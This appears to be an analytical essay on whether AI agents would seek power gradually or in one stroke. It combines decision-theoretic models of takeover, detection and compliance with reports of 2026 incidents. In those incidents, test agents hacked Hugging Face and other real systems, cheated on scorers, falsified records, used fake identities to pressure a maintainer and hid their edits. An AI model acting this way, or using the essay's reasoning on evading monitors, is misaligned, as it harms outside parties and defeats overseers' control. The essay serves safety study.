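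Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict which ones agents with unknown goals would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

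| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first situation because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. We need to know something about what an agent wants before we can say which situation offers more power in a sense that would predict its choice.

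Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for prediction if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty) or something close to it. That chance would tempt most agents unless they were already content or the drawbacks were severe. In a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky, the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI would do.

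This fits Bostrom's remark about rivals of similar strength. Those who expect a gradual takeover can't assume that an argument about a superintelligence with nobody left to stop it also applies to an early AI that steals small amounts.

Tarsney also discusses an AI that has an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, as a scrupulous person might. If we knew nothing about an AI's values, we would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so it might still lean towards power overall. Thorstad would answer that we do know something about them, because developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaving well.

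An agent can also want power without wanting to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

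Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because aligning AIs may not be very hard. But Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### What this means for hacking

None of these results is about crime. Turner and colleagues' theorem ranks options by the outcomes they lead to, and the main model has one agent, no property and no laws. Even if most AIs would choose options that give them more power, we would still need to know whether they would use legal or illegal means to get it.

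Suppose the agent can buy a key or steal one. If it cares only about where it ends up, and nothing can go wrong, the two methods are equally good. If it also cares how it got there, then being in the library with a bought key and being there with a stolen key count as different end states, and the same goes for the workshop and the garden. That makes seven end states, including shutdown, and each method leads to the best one in three cases out of seven. If we know nothing about the agent's values, we therefore have no reason to expect one method rather than the other.

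Suppose a thief has a one-in-five chance of getting caught and shut down. With the same random rewards as before, buying the key gives the agent a power of 3/4, while stealing it gives an average of 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.7. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that buys the key is seeking more power than one that steals it. But if the agent has no money and no way to earn any, and its developers are about to shut it down, stealing is better than the alternative, which gives it only 0.5. Any case for expecting AIs to hack has to come from circumstances like these, which is why Carlsmith's account of an AI's incentives includes the chance of success and how bad failure would be.

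Thorstad's bank robbery example bears more directly on hacking because it is about theft, but it does not rule out smaller offences. Thorstad admits to sometimes bending moral scruples, though not to throwing them aside. Many people who would never rob a bank have kept the extra change when a cashier gave them too much. An AI with ordinary but imperfect scruples might likewise refuse to disempower humanity and still use a little computing time without permission, particularly if it expected nobody to suffer.

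Whether small intrusions could lead to more depends on how the AI's scruples work. Suppose each intrusion is worth five points to the AI and its scruples subtract one. If it judges each intrusion separately, it gains four points each time and never has a reason to stop, even if it would have rejected the whole series at the start. If it considers where the series is heading, the harm to people will eventually outweigh the next gain. An AI that judges each intrusion separately could therefore lack any desire to rule the world, as Thorstad expects, and still take far more than it would have chosen to take at once.

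## When gradual taking would pay an AI better than waiting or striking once

Whether an AI steals depends on its alternatives as well as its scruples. It might do better by carrying on with its job or by waiting until it is stronger. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out what must be true for seeking power to make sense to an AI. Carlsmith thinks writing on the subject, including Carlsmith's own earlier work, has too often relied on a vague idea of instrumental convergence to settle the question.

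### Carlsmith's conditions

The conditions fall into three groups. The agency conditions require that the AI can make plans, that its plans drive its behaviour, that it sticks to them, and that it considers plans that involve defying people. A chatbot doesn't meet these conditions just by writing a good business plan on request, because it isn't carrying out a plan of its own.

The conditions about motivation require an AI to care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a similar distinction between open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, and closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. Extreme power would help with open-ended goals but hardly with closed-ended ones. So an AI with only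 short-term aims might take computing time it could use within the hour, but it would have little reason to spend months on a takeover.

Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet these conditions, or come close, because an AI that can run a business has to plan and care about results. But many useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future.

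The remaining condition is about incentives. By the AI's own standards, its best plan for seizing power has to be better than its best plan for behaving well. Carlsmith divides this comparison into four parts:

- Satisfaction: how much the AI likes its best option that doesn't involve defying people.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
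- Failure aversion: how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad and live under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job and salary, how much she wants $10 million on those terms, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears the police. Instrumental convergence explains why she would find the money useful, but that bears only on how much she wants the $10 million.

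The comparison is much simpler for an AI that could easily take over the world in many different ways. It would have no reason to fear failure and could avoid any method it objected to, so it would only need to see some advantage in ruling the world. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments depend heavily on this case. A weaker AI has to weigh all four parts, and ordinary training might well leave it uninterested in a 1% chance of world control that required a lot of lying, stealing and murder.

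### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that full control of the world is worth 100 to an AI, continuing to comply with its developers is worth 20, and failure is worth 0. A single decisive act would have a 10% chance of success, so attempting one has an expected value of 10.

Gradual accumulation takes 20 steps. Each carries the same chance of detection, *d*, and detection at any step means failure. If the AI completes all 20 undetected, it gains full control half the time. Gradual accumulation is therefore worth 100 × 0.5 × (1 − *d*)^20.

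| Chance of detection per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Value of gradual accumulation | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 | Accumulate |
| 2% | 67% | 33 | Accumulate |
| 5% | 36% | 18 | Comply |
| 10% | 12% | 6 | Comply |

Gradual accumulation is better for the AI than compliance only if the chance of detection at each step is below about 4.5%. Above about 7.7%, it is also worse than the single act. But the single act is never the AI's best option here, because compliance is always worth twice as much as the single act.

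That changes if the AI has little to gain by complying. If its developers are about to retire it, compliance might be worth only 5. It would then accumulate power if each step had less than a 7.7% chance of being detected, and strike at once if the chance was higher. Better detection of small thefts could therefore lead the AI to strike at once, but wouldn't make it comply.

The AI also has to act on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it thinks the chance of detection is 2% per step when it is really 10%, it will start stealing, and its developers will catch it about 88% of the time. A series of failed thefts could therefore mean that AIs are overconfident rather than that theft is a good strategy for them.

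### Acting now or waiting

The example leaves out the treacherous turn, in which the AI complies now and strikes later. Suppose the AI expects that in two years a single act would succeed 60% of the time, but it has a 50% chance of still running then with the same goals. Waiting is then worth 30, leaving aside anything the AI gains by complying in the meantime. That is slightly less than gradual accumulation is worth with a 2% chance of detection per step. With a 3% chance, accumulation is worth 27, so waiting is better.

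Waiting has no advantage in the mathematical model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026). An AI receives a fixed reward in every period it keeps running. People might shut it down in any period, but it can remove that risk for good by taking control, which carries a one-time penalty. In Saklakov's example, the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, and the AI values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. Complying is then worth about 50 times one period's reward. Taking control is worth 99 times that reward, minus the penalty, so the AI will do it if the penalty is less than about 49 times one period's reward.

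Nothing in the model changes while the AI waits, so it either takes control immediately or never does. The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If takeover can fail and failure is worth nothing, the AI needs at least a 51% chance of success, even when the attempt itself carries no penalty. Saklakov's result therefore helps show how a small but repeated risk of shutdown can make compliance unattractive, but we can't use it to determine whether an AI would prefer many small steps to one large one.

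A real AI could gain or lose by waiting. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post that Shlegeris co-wrote, suggests that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could do all of an AI company's research. But an AI that isn't yet that capable should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. Unless it can count on them to pursue its goals, it has to act early, when a single act would almost certainly fail. Gradual accumulation looks best relative to the alternatives in this situation, although an AI this weak may not be able to complete the 20 steps either.

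### What the example leaves out

An AI that fails at step 19 might already have used some of what it took, though the example assumes it is left with nothing. Suppose each completed step also brings it something worth 1, which it keeps even if it later fails. Compliance then becomes the better option when the chance of detection per step reaches about 7.6%, up from about 4.5%.

The AI could also take something once and go back to work. It would get 21 if nobody noticed and 0 if somebody did, so this would be better than complying if the chance of detection were below about 4.8%. Carlsmith mentions that an AI might steal a small amount for some limited purpose and never try to take over. A successful small theft by an AI is therefore weak evidence that it has begun a longer campaign.

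#### How detection works

Investigators usually collect clues before they are certain of anything, so the risk of detection may grow with each step. If it starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point per step, gradual accumulation is worth about 12 instead of 33. The example also treats the risk at each step as independent, which may be badly wrong. There might be a 10% chance that a monitoring system can recognise the kind of theft the AI commits, in which case it will catch the AI at the first step. Otherwise it will miss all 20 steps. Gradual accumulation is then worth 45, compared with 6 if each step carried a separate 10% risk.

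Something similar happens in Shlegeris's story, because the AI takes control of the monitoring first. Suppose that step carries a 30% chance of detection and every later step is safe. The plan is then worth 35, slightly more than a plan of 20 steps with a 2% chance of detection at each. The AI would prefer it to compliance even if the first step carried an almost 60% chance of detection. So we can learn little from an average detection rate unless we also know whether the AI can switch off the detectors.

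Having many copies can make things worse for the AI. If ten copies each attempt the 20 steps separately, with a 2% chance of detection at each step, the chance that all ten go undetected is less than 2%. If developers restrict every copy after finding the first theft, the plan is worth less than 1. But Carlsmith points out that the discovery of one AI could give others a reason to act immediately, because their own position is about to get worse. Developers who catch one copy may therefore need to restrict the rest quickly.

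#### What the AI values

An AI might value its first gains much more than later ones, as most people would value their first million dollars more than their tenth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value resources in this way. If full control were worth only 40 in the worked example, gradual accumulation could never be worth more than 20, so the AI would have no reason to prefer it to compliance even if nobody could detect it.

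But too much caution could encourage small thefts. In another example, an AI can either comply for a 51% chance of a payment worth $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At the level of risk aversion that Forethought uses as its main example, the AI complies. An AI ten times as risk-averse by the same measure steals, because the first $10 gives it nearly two-thirds of all the satisfaction it could ever get from money. This AI might steal repeatedly and still be among the least likely to attempt a takeover.

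Other AIs may refuse to use certain means, whatever the reward. An AI that won't kill anyone can't carry out a decisive act that requires killing, but it might still copy itself to an outside computer. One that won't break into computers might still persuade people to give it money. Carlsmith discusses the worry that a very capable AI would find ways around such rules, for example by telling a lie that its own definition of lying didn't cover. But if developers could reliably make an AI unwilling to lie, manipulate people, hack anything or do anything people would object to at the time, Carlsmith thinks it might not have many routes to power left.

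### What each view has to assume

The case for a gradual takeover is strongest if small steps are hard to detect or an early one disables the monitoring. The case is also stronger if the AI expects to lose its chance by waiting, and if it has fewer scruples about intrusion than about killing. The AI doesn't have to be able to defeat humanity when it starts, but it needs a reasonable chance of gaining that ability by the end.

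In the worked example, the single act is the best option only if its chance of success is above 20%, or above 33% if the AI could accumulate power with a 2% chance of detection per step. A sudden jump in ability could raise the chance of success that far, and so could a long wait, if the AI or a successor with the same goals survived it. Good detection of small thefts also favours the single act, because it makes gradual accumulation less attractive without making a decisive act harder.

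Those who expect people to hand over power can argue that compliance is worth more than 20. If an AI's work brings it a growing budget and more authority, compliance might be worth 40, and theft would then be worthwhile only if the chance of detection was below about 1% per step. They can also argue that trade makes compliance more valuable by giving an AI something to lose. Such an AI may be complying for now only because compliance is bringing it power.

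The view that an AI need not seek power concerns the earlier conditions and the value of full control. An AI may have no long-term goals, or may not want control of the world. If full control is worth less than 40 to it, complying is always better than gradual accumulation, and better by a wider margin than a single act. Thorstad's argument about values also applies, because an AI that cares about people could count their loss of control as a harm. But an AI that does not want to rule could still take the one small thing that is worth 1.

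### What people can change

People have little control over an AI's chance of winning a conflict, except by limiting how capable it becomes. They have more influence over whether the AI gets caught, what it gains by complying, and what training teaches it to value. Carlsmith thinks AI safety research has focused too much on extreme solutions, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and Carlsmith expects a similar mix to help with AIs.

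In the worked example, raising the chance of detection per step from 2% to 5% would make compliance the best option. Making failure worse for the AI would also make gradual accumulation less attractive. If failure were worth −20 instead of 0, gradual accumulation at 2% detection would be worth about 20, the same as compliance. But Carlsmith urges great caution about punishing AIs, for ethical and practical reasons.

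Giving an AI low scores for the small offences that developers detect can also backfire, as Christiano worried. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which each round of such training makes the AI more patient, until developers see no misbehaviour at all. The AI would have stopped stealing but might still attempt a single catastrophic act.

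#### Making compliance worth more

Some unwanted AI goals may be easy to satisfy. An AI might want high scores for its work, and developers could give it those without letting them affect the model that customers use. Redwood Research compares such a goal to hunger, which makes people steal if they can't get food any other way but is otherwise compatible with being a good person. Developers would give the AI most of what it wanted as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control.

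How much people would have to pay an AI to comply depends on the AI. Forethought considers one that values resources in strict proportion to their quantity and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to make complying the better option. The cautious AI with the $394 payment would need only about 10 cents a day, even if it thought there was a 49% chance that people would break their promise. An AI 10,000 times less cautious would need about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable system.

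Forethought's method works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and an extremely powerful AI may not think so. The method also requires the caution an AI learns in training to carry over to a gamble for the whole world, even though developers can train it only on gambles with low stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes experiments on this problem with a small model, Qwen3-8B.

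Small payments would not satisfy every AI either. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to a person who needs only so much oxygen but never stops wanting to improve the world. If even one of an AI's wants is unlimited, its wants as a whole are unlimited. Redwood Research acknowledges that if 90% of an AI's unwanted motivation can be satisfied with small payments and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first part could leave the AI free to concentrate on the second. That danger would be smaller if the AI still cared about losing its rewards.

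The AI also has to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that developers have so much control over an AI that it may struggle to know when they are telling the truth. If the AI in the worked example thinks its developers are only 50% likely to keep their promises, compliance is worth 10 to it instead of 20. Developers could raise its confidence by consistently keeping small promises, including those made during experiments.

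People have a similar reason to doubt the AI's promises. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to this problem. A bargain is usually better for both sides than a war, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. But if one side is growing stronger, the other can expect it to demand better terms later, so neither can rely on today's agreement. This problem would be extreme with an AI whose abilities improve every few months.

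People's bargaining position may also weaken as AIs come to need them less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models an AI that doesn't care about people and leaves them resources only because it needs what they supply or because they could harm it in a conflict. If they couldn't harm it, and it could produce 70% as much without them, it would give up at most 30% of the available resources to keep their help. If it could produce 95% as much, it would give up at most 5%. The paper therefore recommends building ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still stop more independent systems from being developed.

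## What AI agents did when they entered real systems in 2026

Carlsmith's conditions describe when an AI would have reason to seek power. Some direct evidence of what real AI agents do when they get the chance came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, each disclosed that agents had taken actions against outsiders without authorisation from their operators.

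Each of these agents was taking a test of its hacking ability. Its operators had asked it to break into different systems from the ones it attacked.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the largest of these incidents, the OpenAI agents that cooperated to cheat on their tests also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to get a secret piece of text, called the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

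From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators, who included Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

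Agents that were stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on a server they all used. By 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting the flag would have earned full marks, but they had read the published paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

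The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Some agents asked for access to private datasets, and a few received it. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's own servers, and about 700 eventually took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. The agents also copied four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network.

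Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Other agents later attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July they gained full administrator control of a group of computers there, and a security alert that day led OpenAI to discover the agents.

### What the agents wanted from the attack

METR used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most expressed more than one reason.

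| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

By both METR's and OpenAI's accounts, these agents broke into a company to pass a test. METR thinks about 60% of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

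The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Credentials are useful for many tasks, and agents often collected them without a clear idea of how they would help. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". Omohundro and Bostrom predicted something like this. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model and wanted to pass the same kind of test, so their behavior is weak evidence that agents with very different goals would find the same things useful.

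Self-preservation, which is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, mattered less to them. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One still had a very large budget for further work but reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero, which made the sacrifice rational. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, because survival helps an agent only if it can still achieve something. The sacrifices also mean that the agents had partly adopted the group's goals as their own.

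Many of the agents knew they were doing something wrong. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents did have limits, and a few refused to take part at all. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

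Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent showed it could read private files on Hugging Face's servers. This resembles Christiano's worry that AIs might stay obedient until they see others rebel. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted it had permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

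No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered reporting what was going on. But the agents also made little effort to hide from people. Although they often planned how to get past automated security checks, METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive humans. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of the agent's own actions. These falsifications were small trials of a method for fooling the imaginary scorer, and an agent that wanted to deceive its developers could use the same method.

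METR's conclusions about motive rest partly on the work of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators relied on it because they had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many to read themselves. It often accepted an agent's own view of events, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but can't rule that out.

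METR's remit did not cover why the agents behaved like this, but OpenAI looked for causes in their training. It found that agents tried more and more often to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Training had therefore rewarded some agents for breaking in. Steinhardt's story about an AI that hoards information also starts with a habit that developers reward because it seems to help with tasks.

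### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered real systems during tests run with an outside company, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names as Irregular. In each test, Claude had to retrieve hidden information from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and they said it had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had given it access.

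Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it understood the situation |
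|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Kept describing the real internet as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations after its target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
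| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The Mythos 5 case is the clearest example of an ordinary task leading an agent to seek money. The model planned to publish a package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, hoping that its fictional target would install it. Publishing required an account, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency.

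Mythos 5 got no money, but it eventually registered without the phone number. PyPI removed its package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for threats. One of these systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

The model tried only briefly to get money and then found another way to register. An AI that wanted money because it is useful for almost anything would have had a reason to keep looking for it.

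#### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had regularly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic assumed Claude believed this. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements.

To test the explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. While attacking those systems during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions, even though it was able to tell that the systems were real.

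Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this time giving it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was about as likely as before to go ahead. It consistently abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

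The model's recent activity seemed to make it more likely to continue. When Anthropic reminded it to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if that could cause harm. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone. But the model admitted that its actions might do real harm about twice as often when researchers told it that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27% against 13%).

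The internal research model took the question more seriously and stopped when it recognised a real company, but it may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If every further ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping it, the model would have had about a 57% chance of continuing for 100 actions and about a 6% chance of continuing for 500. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely.

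#### Repeating the test

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but a 30% rate would be alarming on the real internet. We don't know whether the newer models would behave the same way there, because they took harmful actions only after saying, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

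The 80% figure also does not measure how often such incidents happen, because the replication deliberately recreated an unusual situation, a test with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the internet was real. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. An agent can behave well in nearly all its work and still behave very badly in a situation its developers never thought to test.

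### Fake identities in the UK institute's tests

Agents in the UK institute's evaluation targeted people as well as computers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

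Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. But the nine runs were not independent. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases agents came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on people being careful.

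Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the company's own four incidents. This is only limited reassurance, because the same model tried to hide what it had done in the UK test. One possible explanation is that it had to get past a suspicious human in the UK test, whereas its obstacles in Anthropic's test were mostly automated systems.

The institute had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. It thinks they acted this way to complete the task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't fully explain their behavior.

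AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack the institute's own systems. OpenAI's agents did both at OpenAI, so their case is closer to Shlegeris's story about a data centre. But as far as the investigators could tell, the agents did not use the OpenAI computers they took over to deceive staff about what they were doing.

### Recklessness, mistaken belief or power-seeking?

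A mistaken belief that they were in a simulation explains only some of these cases. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, and many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was a real outside organisation. The belief best explains the behaviour of Anthropic's internal research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. In replays where Anthropic added a statement that the company was real to the model's reasoning, the model always stopped. The institute says it can't yet be certain what the agents in its own tests believed.

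Recklessness fits the evidence better. Most of the agents couldn't complete their tasks by permitted means and carried on anyway. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up only 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When Anthropic gave its internal research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. An agent that wanted access to other people's computers for its own purposes would have had less reason to take that option.

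But recklessness and instrumental power-seeking are compatible explanations. Recklessness describes how little the agents cared about harm, and instrumental reasoning explains why they chose intrusion, money or deception. OpenAI's agents gained access and computing power, and they recruited one another. Mythos 5 looked for money and tried to win over a software maintainer. Nobody had told them to do these things, and nearly everything they gained or tried to gain belonged to someone else.

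The agents used power as a means and showed little sign of wanting to keep it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. OpenAI's case is less clear because some agents put the group's needs ahead of their own tasks, but the group was still trying to pass a test. The forecast of a gradual takeover also depends on an AI having aims that last beyond its task and give it a reason to keep what it has taken.

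These agents met several of Carlsmith's conditions. They made plans, followed them for many hours or days, and considered plans that involved defying people. But they appear to have lacked a goal that extended far beyond the test. An AI with longer-term aims would have had good reason to avoid the attack on Hugging Face, which did not improve the agents' scores. After discovering the attack, OpenAI locked away the main model involved and stopped training it.

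For the same reason, we can learn little from the incidents about Bostrom's treacherous turn, because an AI waiting for a better chance would have tried to stay out of reports like these.

The agents' gains sometimes outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server that had carried the message board. In the UK tests, later agents reused an earlier one's accounts. Access can therefore accumulate across a series of agents even if each one is only trying to finish its own task. None of the scenarios described earlier depends on this accumulation, but it would make a gradual loss of control possible with less ambitious AIs.

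### How quickly people noticed

The calculations in the previous section depended on the chance that someone would detect each step. In these incidents, people were often slow to notice. Axios reports that two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. The incident that Anthropic discovered in August had taken place in January.

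In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The UK institute stopped all the runs within an hour of being alerted, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

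Most of these agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, so the delays were due more to weak monitoring than to the agents' skill. Better monitoring might have made a large difference. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to check agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tested a similar system that reviews transcripts afterwards, it missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

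### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

The developers and the institute had turned off safeguards that customers normally encounter, to measure the models' full abilities. This probably mattered a lot. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail.

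But developers also use AI agents without all of these protections, including in their own research. The agents in Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's scenarios work inside an AI company, which is where OpenAI's agents caused the most trouble. The safeguards customers see are therefore less reassuring about those scenarios than about everyday use.

The nature of the tasks is a more serious limit. An agent that has spent hours trying to break into one computer may find it natural to try another, but the same model might never consider this while preparing a tax return. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave this way when nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack. But OpenAI traced its agents' first improvised messages to ordinary training tasks in May. One of the earliest attempts to get around the internet restrictions came from an agent that couldn't open the files it needed to complete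 a spreadsheet.

There are also few cases, and Mythos 5 caused both the most troubling incident at Anthropic and most of the problems in the UK. Anthropic regards it as an outlier among its models. If that is right, better training may prevent much of this behaviour. But Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe.

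Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last. The investigation Cotra took part in did not cover the most important question for the forecast, which is whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

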